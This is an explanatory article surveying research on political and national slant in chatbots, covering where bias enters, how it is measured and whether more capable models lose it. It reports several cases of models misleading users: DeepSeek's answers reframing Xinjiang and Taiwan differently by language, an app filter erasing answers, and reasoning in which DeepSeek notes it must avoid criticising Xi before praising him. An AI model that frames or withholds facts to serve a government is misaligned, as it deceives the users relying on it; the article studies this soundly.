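# Political and national bias in AI models from different countries, and whether greater capability removes it

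## What political and national bias in a chatbot is, where it enters and how it is measured

Political and national bias in a chatbot, or slant, is a measurable tendency of its answers to favour one party, ideology, government or country over another. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or the Chinese DeepSeek runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write text by training on very large amounts of it. Many people now ask chatbots political questions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible British voters may have used one to inform their choice. Researchers have measured slant in models from China, the United States and Europe. Some developers regard it as a short-term fault that more capable models will correct.

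DeepSeek's answers about the status of Taiwan are an example of slant. The island has its own elected government, but the People's Republic of China (PRC) claims it as part of its territory. In *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, Li (2025) asked DeepSeek in Chinese and English whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. The Chinese answer was that Taiwan had always been an inseparable part of China. The English answer was 662 words on the island's government and legal status, and described Taiwan as independent in practice though not widely recognised. Seconds later, the line "Let's talk about something else" replaced the English answer on the screen.

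American models can also answer differently depending on the language or script of the prompt. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament who also teaches at National Taiwan University, tested a model from the American chipmaker NVIDIA on the statement that Taiwan is part of the PRC. The probability that the model would answer yes was 0.91 when the statement was in the Simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China and 0.06 when the same sentence was in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan. In English it was 0.03.

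### The forms slant takes

False statements are the easiest form of bias to check. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a test of 11 AI tools on ten false pro-China claims, conducted for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

An answer can be slanted even if everything in it is true. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) lists ways to mislead using only true facts: leaving out important ones, picking convenient examples, framing events so that their meaning changes, and casting doubt on some sources but not others. Omission and framing usually occur together. When Li asked DeepSeek in Chinese about the camps in Xinjiang, the region where China has interned large numbers of Uyghur Muslims,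 the answer described vocational training centres with wide public support. The English answer used the words "mass detention" before it too disappeared.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, use the term "state-aligned framing" for answers that advance the government's official account of a subject. They studied models that describe pictures, and one of their examples is a caption that describes the photograph of a man facing tanks in Beijing in 1989 as "a military parade". They sort such answers into endorsement of the official line, substitution of another account for the documented one (the most common type), and deflection.

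A refusal shows the user that something is missing, so they can look elsewhere, but a fluent, distorted answer gives no such warning. Yang and colleagues score refusal and framing separately because a model can stop refusing and keep reframing, and a study that counted only refusals would record that change as progress. Fisher, Appel and colleagues also point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that a model that declines requests from only one political side is biased, even if each refusal looks neutral on its own.

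Word choice alone can express a political position. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026), a benchmark of 17 models, lists official Chinese phrases about Taiwan, such as "sacred territory" and "reunification of the motherland". Official Chinese names for the 1989 protests include "turmoil" and "counter-revolutionary riot". Whether such a name indicates bias depends largely on whether the model uses it in its own voice or attributes it to the Chinese authorities. Political wording also appears in answers on harmless subjects. For example, DeepSeek's Chinese-language answer on Taiwan's geography called the island's tallest mountain the highest peak in "Eastern China".

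The last form is unequal willingness to help. The Taipei Times (2025) relayed one user's complaint that Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had caused an outage by refusing a task when the prompt included a table of markets that listed Taiwan and China as separate countries. That is a single anecdote, but unequal help can also take the form of differences in the length and care of answers. Li's request for Taiwanese food recommendations produced one paragraph in Chinese, about the traditional culture of the Chinese nation, and a 740-word guide in English. OpenAI divides bias differently, using a five-part definition.

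### Where slant enters

A developer builds a model in stages, and a company then wraps it in a service. Slant can enter at each step.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, mostly web pages. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Ceron and colleagues sampled the collections behind three openly documented models and used other language models to classify the documents. Only about 5.4% of the documents leaned politically, and among these, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55. They then compared the stance of the documents on eight policy issues with the stance of the models trained on them. The correlation averaged 0.88 across all the models and training stages, and it was already strong in two of the three base models.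 Eight issues are few points for a correlation, and it cannot prove that the documents caused the models' lean, but it fits the simplest explanation, which is that they did.

National slant has a similar source. Ko found that, in 740,000 Chinese web documents, passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters used PRC terms 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters. The script of a question may influence which body of text a model draws on, which would explain the split in NVIDIA's model.

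Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, ratings of which answers people prefer, and often written rules. These data contain less political content than web text, but that content can be more lopsided. In the example answers for OLMo 3, one of the three models Ceron and colleagues studied, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to one. Governments can also influence this stage. Chinese regulations require public AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbid content that would incite the splitting of the country, and a developer can train a model to comply.

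The third point of entry is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or business places before the user's message. A few sentences there can outweigh a great deal of training. Ko scored models from −1 (consistent agreement with the PRC's position) to +1 (consistent agreement with Taiwan's). One version of Qwen, modified to stop it from refusing, still said in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English that Taiwan is part of the PRC, but with a four-sentence system prompt it scored between +0.93 and +0.97.

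Many chatbots also search the web and base their answers on the pages they find, so the slant of those pages passes into the answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembled 118 million articles from state media and found that drawing on those aimed at foreign readers made a model's answers diverge more from one language to another. Russian and Ukrainian state outlets in the collection, for instance, take opposite stances on Crimea, so a search that returns Russian articles will give the chatbot a different account from one that returns Ukrainian articles. Lin and Blachez likewise attribute the gap between Mandarin and English in their audit to the sources and systems the chatbots rely on in each language.

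Finally, a service can put filters around the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's official app monitors both the user's question and the model's reply, and interrupts or overwrites the reply on subjects such as Taiwan. That matches what Li saw when the model wrote a detailed English answer and something outside the model removed it.

Pretraining and post-training shape the model's weights, the numbers that a user downloads to run an open-weight model on another computer. System prompts, search and filters are part of the service and don't come with the download, though whoever runs the model can add new ones. *R1dacted* (2025) used this difference to separate the layers by testing a copy of DeepSeek's R1 model run locally, without the company's app. The model still refused some questions about China and answered others with stock praise,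 in both cases skipping the written reasoning that normally precedes its answers. Outsiders cannot separate the layers of a closed model this way, so a slanted answer from one may come from any of the five points. The distinction also limits what greater capability could achieve. A stronger model might conceivably weigh its training text with more judgement, but a filter works the same way whichever model it is applied to.

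### How researchers measure it

A common way to measure a model's political bias is to give it a political quiz made for people. The Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Each has four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. The test places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

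*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that the results depend heavily on the test's format. When models were free to decline, even the most compliant of the ten gave no usable choice on about a quarter of the propositions, and several gave none on any. Ten of the 12 earlier studies the researchers reviewed had avoided this problem by using prompts that forced a choice. With such prompts, trivial rewording changed the scores. Asking Mistral 7B how it "perceives" a proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", shifted its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0. Across paraphrases, the scores of both models tested this way moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. When the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post, instead of a multiple-choice answer, one model reversed its usual answer on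 19 of the 62 propositions and the other on 23, always from agreement to disagreement.

The Political Compass test is fair evidence of the direction of a model's lean but poor evidence of its size. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites earlier work in which different questionnaires agreed on the direction of the lean. The data from Röttger and colleagues partly support this, because both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every paraphrase. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), Faulborn, Sen and colleagues built an alternative measure from political science theory and classified 88,110 responses from 11 models. They found that the Political Compass exaggerates the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5, but that models trained to follow instructions still generally came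 out further left than those without such training.

Voting-advice questionnaires are closer to real party politics. They come from websites that match a voter's answers with parties' positions before an election. Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from such sites in seven European countries, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. To limit the effect of wording, they put each statement in six forms, including a negation and a reversal, under 12 different instructions, and sampled 30 answers each time, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A score near +1 or −1 means the model has a steady position. A score near 0 means it swings between agreeing and disagreeing, not that it has a balanced view. Models still have to agree or disagree with each statement, and base models often fail to do either. One of the three model families produced so many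 invalid answers that its correlation with its training data was not statistically significant.

Free answers resemble ordinary use much more closely, but somebody has to grade them. Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a second language model with a scoring guide. Yang and colleagues had two judges grade 21,708 responses and asked three human experts to check 200 of them. The judges matched the human majority in 89.2% of cases. Both judges and the humans found that Chinese models reframed more than the others, but the size of the gap ranged from 1.6 to 3.2 times, depending on the judge.

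A judge model can also be too similar to the models it grades. Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4o to label how several models, including GPT-4o itself, handled political questions, and GPT-4o came closest to the behaviour the researchers wanted. Their check with two human annotators, on 15 outputs per dataset, found 75% agreement. The result may well be right, but it would be more credible if the judge had come from another company.

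Paired comparison simplifies the grader's task to choosing which of two answers is more favourable to a given government or party. The more-favourable rate for one kind of answer is the share of pairs in which graders choose it, and 50% means no difference. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, once in Chinese and once in English. They translated each pair of answers into the same language, removed the labels and had nine research assistants choose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. To test whether Chinese prompts produce warmer answers on every subject, the researchers repeated the procedure with 191 questions unrelated to China, and the rate fell to about 50%.

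The rate depends on the number of wins, not their size. A pair in which one answer calls China an autocracy and the other calls it a democracy counts the same as a pair that differs by one adjective. The rate also only compares the answers with each other, so equally flattering answers in both languages would give a rate of 50%, and a rate of 75% doesn't show which language gets the slanted answer.

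### What would count as neutral

To judge whether an answer is slanted, a researcher needs a baseline, meaning an account of what an unslanted answer would be. One candidate is the median opinion in a country, but that differs between countries. The median view of Taiwan's status in Taipei, for example, is unlikely to match the one in Beijing.

Another approach is to give each side equal space, and Stray proposes a way a survey could measure this. People on each side would be asked whether an answer fairly includes their view, among others, and the best answer would be the one with the highest approval that all sides share equally. Stray had a small model answer whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. One answer concluded that it was not, a second that it might be, and a third set out the arguments for both positions. Stray expects the third to do best, though perhaps with only 20% approval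 from each side. Equal space would be absurd for questions such as the shape of the earth, so Stray would include only positions that many people hold or that affect many people, though somebody would have to decide which positions qualify.

Expert consensus settles whether the earth is flat, but it helps less with abortion or immigration, where much of the disagreement is about values. The remaining option is for a chatbot to have no opinion.

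Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible in any of these senses. The idea of neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. The political centre is itself a position, and silence tends to help whichever side is stronger. Nor could anyone confirm that a system was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. In practice, people with their own views also produce and select the training data, and a model whose answers vary by chance can be balanced on average but slanted in a particular reply. The argument works best against absolute neutrality. Fisher and colleagues allow that a narrower kind, which only forbids justifying political principles by the superiority of one way of life, may be possible for people who accept the values it rests on.

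They conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, which can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to do it. In a single answer, a chatbot can refuse, offer related information while avoiding the question, present every reasonable viewpoint, or take a side and say so. Developers can also design a whole system to treat all users and comparable topics alike, design it to mirror each user's politics, or document its leanings. The eighth way is to let people choose among systems with different slants. Each has drawbacks. Refusing is safe and clear but may keep people from learning their rights, while presenting every reasonable viewpoint can make a weak claim seem as credible as a strong one.

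Suppose a chatbot, asked about Taiwan, says that Beijing regards the island as an inalienable part of China, that the government in Taipei regards the Republic of China (Taiwan) as a sovereign state, and that most countries have no formal relations with it. The answer meets the standard of equal space because it states both claims and endorses neither, but it fails the benchmark that Ko published in February 2026. That benchmark requires an answer to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, penalises evasion, and fails any answer that contains certain official Chinese phrases. These include "inalienable part", and an answer that uses the phrase fails even if it attributes it to Beijing.

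Ko ran into this problem in the later study. When Ko applied keyword rules of this kind to new answers, the rules failed the models closest to Taiwan's position, mostly because those models had mentioned Beijing's claim in order to attribute it to Beijing or deny it. Ko's remedy is to judge factual questions by the constitution of the Republic of China, a baseline that Beijing would hardly accept. Even the names used in the test statements changed the result. In Simplified Chinese, NVIDIA's model scored +0.05, indistinguishable from zero, on statements that mostly said "Taiwan" and sometimes called the PRC "China". On statements that said "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and named the PRC in full, the same model's score was on Taiwan's side.

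## The argument that more capable models will lose their bias

In February 2023, less than three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI agreed that many of its users' complaints about unfair political answers were valid and promised to reduce "both glaring and subtle biases". Its blog post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) described any political favouritism left over from training as "bugs, not features". OpenAI planned to give clearer guidelines to the people who rate the model's answers and to publish information about who those people were. The post did not suggest that a more powerful model would be fairer by itself.

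Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to suggesting it. In the week of GPT-4's release in March 2023, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not been proud of ChatGPT's bias at launch and that it had "gotten much better with GPT-4". According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, he also expected that OpenAI could make its systems "way less biased than any human", because they would carry no "emotional load". At a Bloomberg technology conference later that year, he pointed to "the progress from model to model". Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*, a collection of his remarks there, shows that he also cited a study in which GPT-4 showed less bias than people on implicit-bias tests. These tests measure automatic associations, for example between a race and unpleasant words, so they are weak evidence about how a model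 treats parties or governments.

Altman made the claim more broadly in July 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference on capital rules for large banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), an audience member asked about credit scoring, and whether AI would pick up patterns that nobody wants in lending decisions. Altman answered that models are "so steerable" that they will generally ignore a factor if the user tells them to, and that AIs are "dispassionate and unemotional". He said AI, "correctly built", could therefore be "a significant debiasing force in many industries". MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, objected that people program AI and build their own biases into it. That is a fair answer to "dispassionate", but Altman had already allowed for it by saying "correctly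 built". He was also speaking generally and did not mention politics.

Other companies and testers have promised or reported progress. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) quotes Meta as saying that its goal with the Llama 4 models was "to remove bias", though experts suspected that it really wanted to please the American right. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reported that the GPT-5 models were 30% less biased than their predecessors. *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, a more recent article, found that the top models mostly gave measured answers about a current conflict involving the United States and Israel, "a far cry" from a few months earlier, but still had major room for improvement. New models are usually both more capable and trained with new methods, so none of this shows which change reduced the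 bias.

Altman told Fridman that "no two people are ever going to agree" that one model is unbiased on every topic. When Fridman raised political pressure, Altman accepted that there might be pressure to build a biased system, and said he had meant only that the technology "will be capable of being much less biased". On this view, greater capability lets developers achieve low bias if they want it. A stronger claim is that greater capability will reduce bias whatever developers want. At least four arguments could support this stronger claim, each based on a different idea of where bias comes from.

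### Bias as factual error

If bias consists of false statements, and more capable models make fewer of them, then more capable models will be less biased. This argument is strong for claims that anyone can check. A chatbot that repeats one of the false pro-China claims in NewsGuard's audit makes a mistake, and a model that knows more about the subject is more likely to avoid it.

Incompetence also explains some apparent bias. In The Singju Post's transcript, Fridman describes a test by the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who asked an early ChatGPT to say positive things about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The passage on Biden was longer, and when Peterson asked for two passages of equal length, ChatGPT failed to produce them. Altman replied that counting words and characters is hard for models built this way. A model that counted better could have made the passages equally long, but poor counting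 doesn't explain why the original passage on Biden was longer.

Many political disputes would continue even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two people can accept the same evidence about abortion and still disagree about whether it should be legal. A well-informed model will know that the government in Taipei collects taxes and holds elections in Taiwan, but whether that makes Taiwan a state depends partly on what a state is, which more information doesn't settle. A model can also slant an accurate answer by leaving out inconvenient facts.

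Accuracy can conflict with balance. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who insists on neutrality may have to include lower-quality material, including misinformation. If one side of a dispute relies more on false claims, a model will agree with that side less often as it becomes more accurate, and a test that rewards equal treatment will score it as more biased.

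### Reasoning past slanted sources

Some optimists expect a sufficiently capable model to overcome the bias in its training data by comparing sources, recognising propaganda and discounting it. People who grow up among racists sometimes reject racism in a similar way, because they notice that the beliefs around them are inconsistent and work out where those beliefs came from. Elon Musk's plan to have his company's model, Grok, correct the text it will later be trained on depends on a similar expectation.

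A partisan form of the argument holds that models lean left because they are clever enough to find the correct, progressive answers. *LLMs Will Probably Lean Left Regardless of Who's Right*, an essay from the business newsletter Capital Gains, describes this as a popular hypothesis but attributes the lean to who writes the training text. People with a progressive outlook are more likely to choose journalism over better-paid work. Anyone who wants change also has to describe and defend it, while people who are content with things as they are may write nothing. For example, most Americans in 1986 were untroubled by the absence of gay marriage, but few would have thought of writing an article about it. If this is right, the text would lean left whether or not the left was correct, and a model's lean would not be evidence that it had reasoned its way there.

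Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether learning to predict text is enough to make a model favour true statements over false ones. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some versions of the data the errors were random. In others, a single false rule produced the wrong answer to every problem of a given type. He then measured how each model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones that the error generator could have written:

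share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + P(false 1) + P(false 2) + …]

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. With random errors, models of 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 59.0%, so they had partly filtered out the errors. With the consistent false rule, models of every size up to 86 million parameters scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Larger models, of up to 3.08 billion parameters, scored between 54.5% and 56.8% with random errors but stayed within a point of 50% with the consistent rule. The models ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. They did rank correct solutions above those that followed one false rule of a different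 design, for reasons that remain unclear.

Propaganda is more like the consistent rule than like random error, because many outlets repeat the same account. But Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and can reason in writing before they answer. Their training data also include rival accounts of the same events and a good deal of writing about propaganda, whereas the small models in the experiment were trained only on mathematics problems. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a capable assistant can spot organised falsehood, but it is evidence against the idea that models will learn to do so from prediction alone.

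If prediction is not enough to remove the bias, much of the correction has to come from post-training, which rewards the answers that the developer's raters and rules favour. Raters who distrust a state newspaper will reward a model for discounting it, while raters who must follow that government's rules may penalise the model for doing so. Altman told Fridman that he was "most nervous about" the bias of the human raters, and that choosing them was the part of the process OpenAI understood least.

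Even a shared standard of good reasoning might not settle whether models are biased. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Will American soft power triumph through AI?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that leading models are remarkably similar because they all reflect "Western notions of rationality, discourse, and objectivity". If so, models from different countries might come to weigh sources in much the same way, but a government that rejects those notions could still call the result Western bias.

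### Following the instruction to be neutral

A developer can also tell a model to be neutral. More capable models follow instructions more exactly, so they should be more neutral when asked. There is some good evidence for this. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which Andrew Hall and his coauthors prompted models to take a neutral stance, and users found the answers less biased and of higher quality. On the death penalty, for instance, a Google model acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments from both sides. Altman told Fridman that the techniques for making models behave as intended often make them more capable too, and vice versa.

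But the same skill also works for other instructions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models political personas and scored them on the Political Compass. Without a persona, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored −2.73 on the economic axis, which is left of centre. With a laissez-faire persona it scored +6.94, and with a Marxist one −7.42. In both the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, the larger models followed their personas more clearly than the smaller ones, and only the larger ones made good use of detailed descriptions. However, models given a persona that was both left-wing and authoritarian were much better at being left-wing than at being authoritarian.

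*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* found a similar pattern. Every model moved in the intended direction when given a right-wing authoritarian persona. With a left-wing libertarian persona, the smaller models became more libertarian but did not always move left on economics. Every model with at least 70 billion parameters did both. The study covered too few models to support a general conclusion about size.

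Following a developer's rules probably draws on much the same ability as playing a persona. A government that requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" could therefore expect a better model to comply more exactly, including on sensitive questions where a weaker one would make the restriction obvious by refusing or repeating a stock phrase. In the Federal Reserve transcript, Altman also said that he thinks of AI as a tool and doesn't expect it to have "independent morality", and nothing would lead such a tool to correct the bias of the person instructing it.

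Developers who sincerely want neutrality still have to define it. *AI's Political Architecture* points out that there is no shared standard for trustworthy, truth-seeking systems. Greater capability helps a model follow precise instructions, but a model that perfectly follows one definition of neutrality, such as equal space for each side, will look biased to someone who defines it differently.

### Users, buyers and competition

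The last argument is that competition should push companies to remove bias as their products improve, if users dislike biased answers and can easily switch to another chatbot. Hall's results give this some support, because users were also more likely to trust the neutral answers.

People may reward something different in practice. Fisher and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. Altman suspected this in 2023, when he said that people mostly want a model trained to "the worldview they subscribe to", as quoted in New Atlas' *Mightier than the sword*, an edited selection from the Fridman interview. The market may already be moving that way, since Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes new chatbots on conservative social media sites that are "dividing the chatbot landscape". Such competition would give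 each group of customers a model slanted toward its own views.

National bias seems to put off even fewer customers. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that phone apps powered by Chinese models are among the most popular in the world. In Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng says that countries across Africa have adopted Chinese models far more widely than American ones, and that many nations choose them because they want an open alternative. A business that wants a model to run on its own computers may never ask it about Tiananmen Square. In that case, greater capability could spread biased models more widely by attracting users who choose them for other reasons.

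Governments also decide which products can be sold. In the New Atlas selection, Altman imagined countries agreeing on broad limits for AI and then having their own versions within those limits, with different rules on free speech. A company that needs a censor's approval to reach customers has little to gain from removing the bias the censor requires.

### The orthogonality thesis

Philosophers have discussed the more general question of whether greater intelligence brings better goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that it need not, because almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. An AI could be very skilled at all three and use them only to count the grains of sand on an island.

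The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On that view, an agent could learn every fact about a subject and still not care about it. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume being right. He argues that even if fully understanding a moral truth would motivate anyone, an agent might be excellent at planning and prediction and still lack the faculty needed to understand it.

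*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, which defends the thesis, looks at highly intelligent people and suggests that their intelligence did not strongly affect their ethics. That weakens the comparison with people who outgrow a racist upbringing. Some intelligent people outgrow the prejudices they were raised with, but others have used their intelligence to defend theirs.

Applied to chatbots, the thesis means that a highly capable model could in principle be slanted. Bostrom also argues that if designers succeed in giving an agent a goal, a more intelligent agent will pursue it more resourcefully. That would apply to a propagandist's goal too. But the thesis concerns only what is possible, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not make any particular combination of intelligence and goal easy to build. The methods companies actually use might still tend to produce models that are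 both capable and fair. The thesis is also about final goals, and much slant may not involve one. A model that calls Taiwan's tallest mountain the highest peak in "Eastern China" may be repeating the wording of its training text.

The optimists have a good reply on questions of fact. Bostrom's definition of intelligence includes prediction, and it is hard to predict well from false beliefs. A model that is badly mistaken about which army holds a town would also make mistakes about supply routes and where the fighting will move next. If a model reasons honestly, so that its answer follows from the evidence it has considered, greater ability should make factual distortions harder to sustain. To preserve a distortion, someone would have to stop the model from drawing more and more conclusions that conflict with it.

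But a model can contain accurate information and still not give it. DeepSeek's answers about the Xinjiang camps differed so much between Chinese and English that the model evidently had material for both accounts. DeepSeek's R1 model also skipped its usual written reasoning on some questions about China, and better reasoning cannot correct an answer if the model doesn't use it.

### What the claim predicts

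If capability itself removes bias, slant should shrink as Chinese, Russian, American and European models improve, even without training aimed at reducing it. Models from rival countries should give increasingly similar answers about the same leaders and disputes, and each model's answers should vary less between languages. Bias in framing and omission should decrease along with refusals and false statements.

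Other results would favour a narrower explanation. If bias fell only where developers trained against it, that would support Altman's modest claim that capable models can be made fair, but not the bolder claim. If false claims became rarer while leanings on questions of value stayed the same, only the argument from factual error would hold. If more capable models promoted an official line more effectively wherever a government wanted them to, greater capability would strengthen the developer's choice instead of correcting it.

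The fairest test compares models that share the same data and training methods, and so differ in little but size. Size is only one part of capability, but one early result goes against the prediction. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models leaned further towards the libertarian left than smaller ones.

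## Models from different regions compared on the same people and disputes

In one of the broadest comparisons of models from different countries, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures. Six of the models were American, four Chinese, three Russian and two French, and there was one each from Germany, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The researchers, most of them at Ghent University in Belgium, collected the answers in November and December 2024. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2026.

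### From descriptions to a map

The names came from Pantheon, a database of famous people based on Wikipedia. Buyl and colleagues kept people who were born after 1850, lived past 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). They included every activist, diplomat and political scientist who met these conditions, but only the better-known people in other occupations.

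The study tested how models behave in ordinary use, so it avoided political quizzes. It first gave a model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", the contractor who leaked American surveillance secrets. A new conversation then showed the same model its own description, attributed to "someone", and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to pick one of five options, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude picked "neutral". In trials, models had often refused when asked directly for a moral evaluation, and they refused less often when the text was presented as someone else's work.

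Each model graded its own descriptions, so a high rating could mean that the description was flattering or that the model rated a bland description generously. Buyl and colleagues count both as part of the model's ideological position. Having one outside judge grade all the descriptions would have shown how much each factor contributed.

The researchers converted the thousands of ratings to numbers between 0 and 1. They also had GPT-4 label every figure using 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or criticism of it. The tags were adapted from the Manifesto Project, which categorises the content of political parties' programmes. Snowden's tags included human rights and a negative view of the United States. The researchers then averaged the ratings of everyone who shared a tag, which gave 61 averages for each model in each language, such as GPT-4o in French.

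Principal component analysis, a statistical method, reduced these lists to a two-dimensional map. The first axis was the direction along which the lists differed most. It accounted for 54.7% of the variation and ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second axis, at right angles to the first, captured as much of the remaining variation as possible. It accounted for 11.3% of the total and ran from criticism of China to support for a free-market world with several centres of power. The map leaves out about a third of the variation.

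Buyl and colleagues wanted to chart differences between models without deciding which were biased, and they subtracted the averages before comparing regions and languages. Their results therefore have no neutral baseline. They show that one group of models rates some kind of politician more favorably than another group does, but not which group is fair.

### Regions, languages and companies

Western models gave relatively favourable ratings to people associated with human rights, equality, peace and minority groups. Chinese models gave particularly unfavourable ratings to people with a negative view of the People's Republic of China. Russian models gave relatively favourable ratings to people associated with traditional morality and, somewhat contradictorily, to both supporters and critics of the United States. The two Gulf models differed most from the rest, and rated people associated with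 human rights, equality and minority groups lower than the Western, Chinese and Russian models did.

The contrast was greatest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models preferred were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

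That comparison changes both the country and the language, and language alone also affected the ratings. In Chinese, average ratings across all the models that could answer in the language were higher for people with a positive view of the People's Republic and lower for its critics. In Russian, ratings were higher for people sympathetic to Russia or the Soviet Union and for critics of the West. Ratings in English, French and Spanish were similar and favoured people associated with human rights and multiculturalism.

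Language also affects the regional averages, because Buyl and colleagues tested each model only in languages it supports. The Gulf models answered in Arabic and English, so half of their answer sets were in Arabic, compared with about one in eight for the Western models. Some of what looks like a Gulf viewpoint may therefore be an effect of answering in Arabic.

Differences between companies in the same country are easier to interpret, because the researchers compared the American models only in English and the Chinese models only in Chinese. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok 1.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to xAI's, and Meta's were closer to Google's, which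 does not match the companies' public reputations very well.

Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen gave more favourable responses about people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan gave more favourable responses about people associated with central planning. The two models also differed over whether they favoured figures who supported the United States and Europe or those who supported China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for Chinese customers, while Alibaba wants to do well in international rankings. Both companies work under the same government, so nationality alone cannot explain these differences.

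The averages do not mean that each answer is visibly partisan. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), Tijl De Bie, a co-author of the study, says the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could matter because so many people will use these models.

### World leaders, news issues and old conflicts

The pattern is less clear when models are asked directly for their opinions. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) surveyed GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and the French model Mistral over three days in March 2025. The models rated six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

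DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three models did, and was the only one not to rate him negatively overall. But it rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, higher still, and put Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Among places, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the foreign models did. Grok gave most leaders the lowest ratings of the four models, but rated Ukraine's Volodymyr Zelenskyy very positively, although Musk was publicly criticising him at the time.

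DeepSeek leaned towards China more than other models did, but it did not view Xi more favourably than some Western leaders. Chang and colleagues attribute the second result to its training data. DeepSeek has said it drew on Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, 46% of which are in English and less than 6% in Chinese. Training data does not fully explain why DeepSeek treated Xi more kindly than other models did. In its reasoning before one answer, DeepSeek wrote that it had to avoid commenting on his domestic policies, and the answer then declared resolute support for his leadership.

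The audit also tested whether favouring a leader could make a model more likely to accept false claims about them. The researchers told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to regard a leader, then asked how far they agreed with rumours about that leader. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more readily both models accepted flattering falsehoods, such as that Vladimir Putin rides bears. The assigned opinion had less effect on their agreement with hostile falsehoods, especially for GPT-4o. Because the researchers assigned the opinions, the test does not measure how often the models' own views mislead people.

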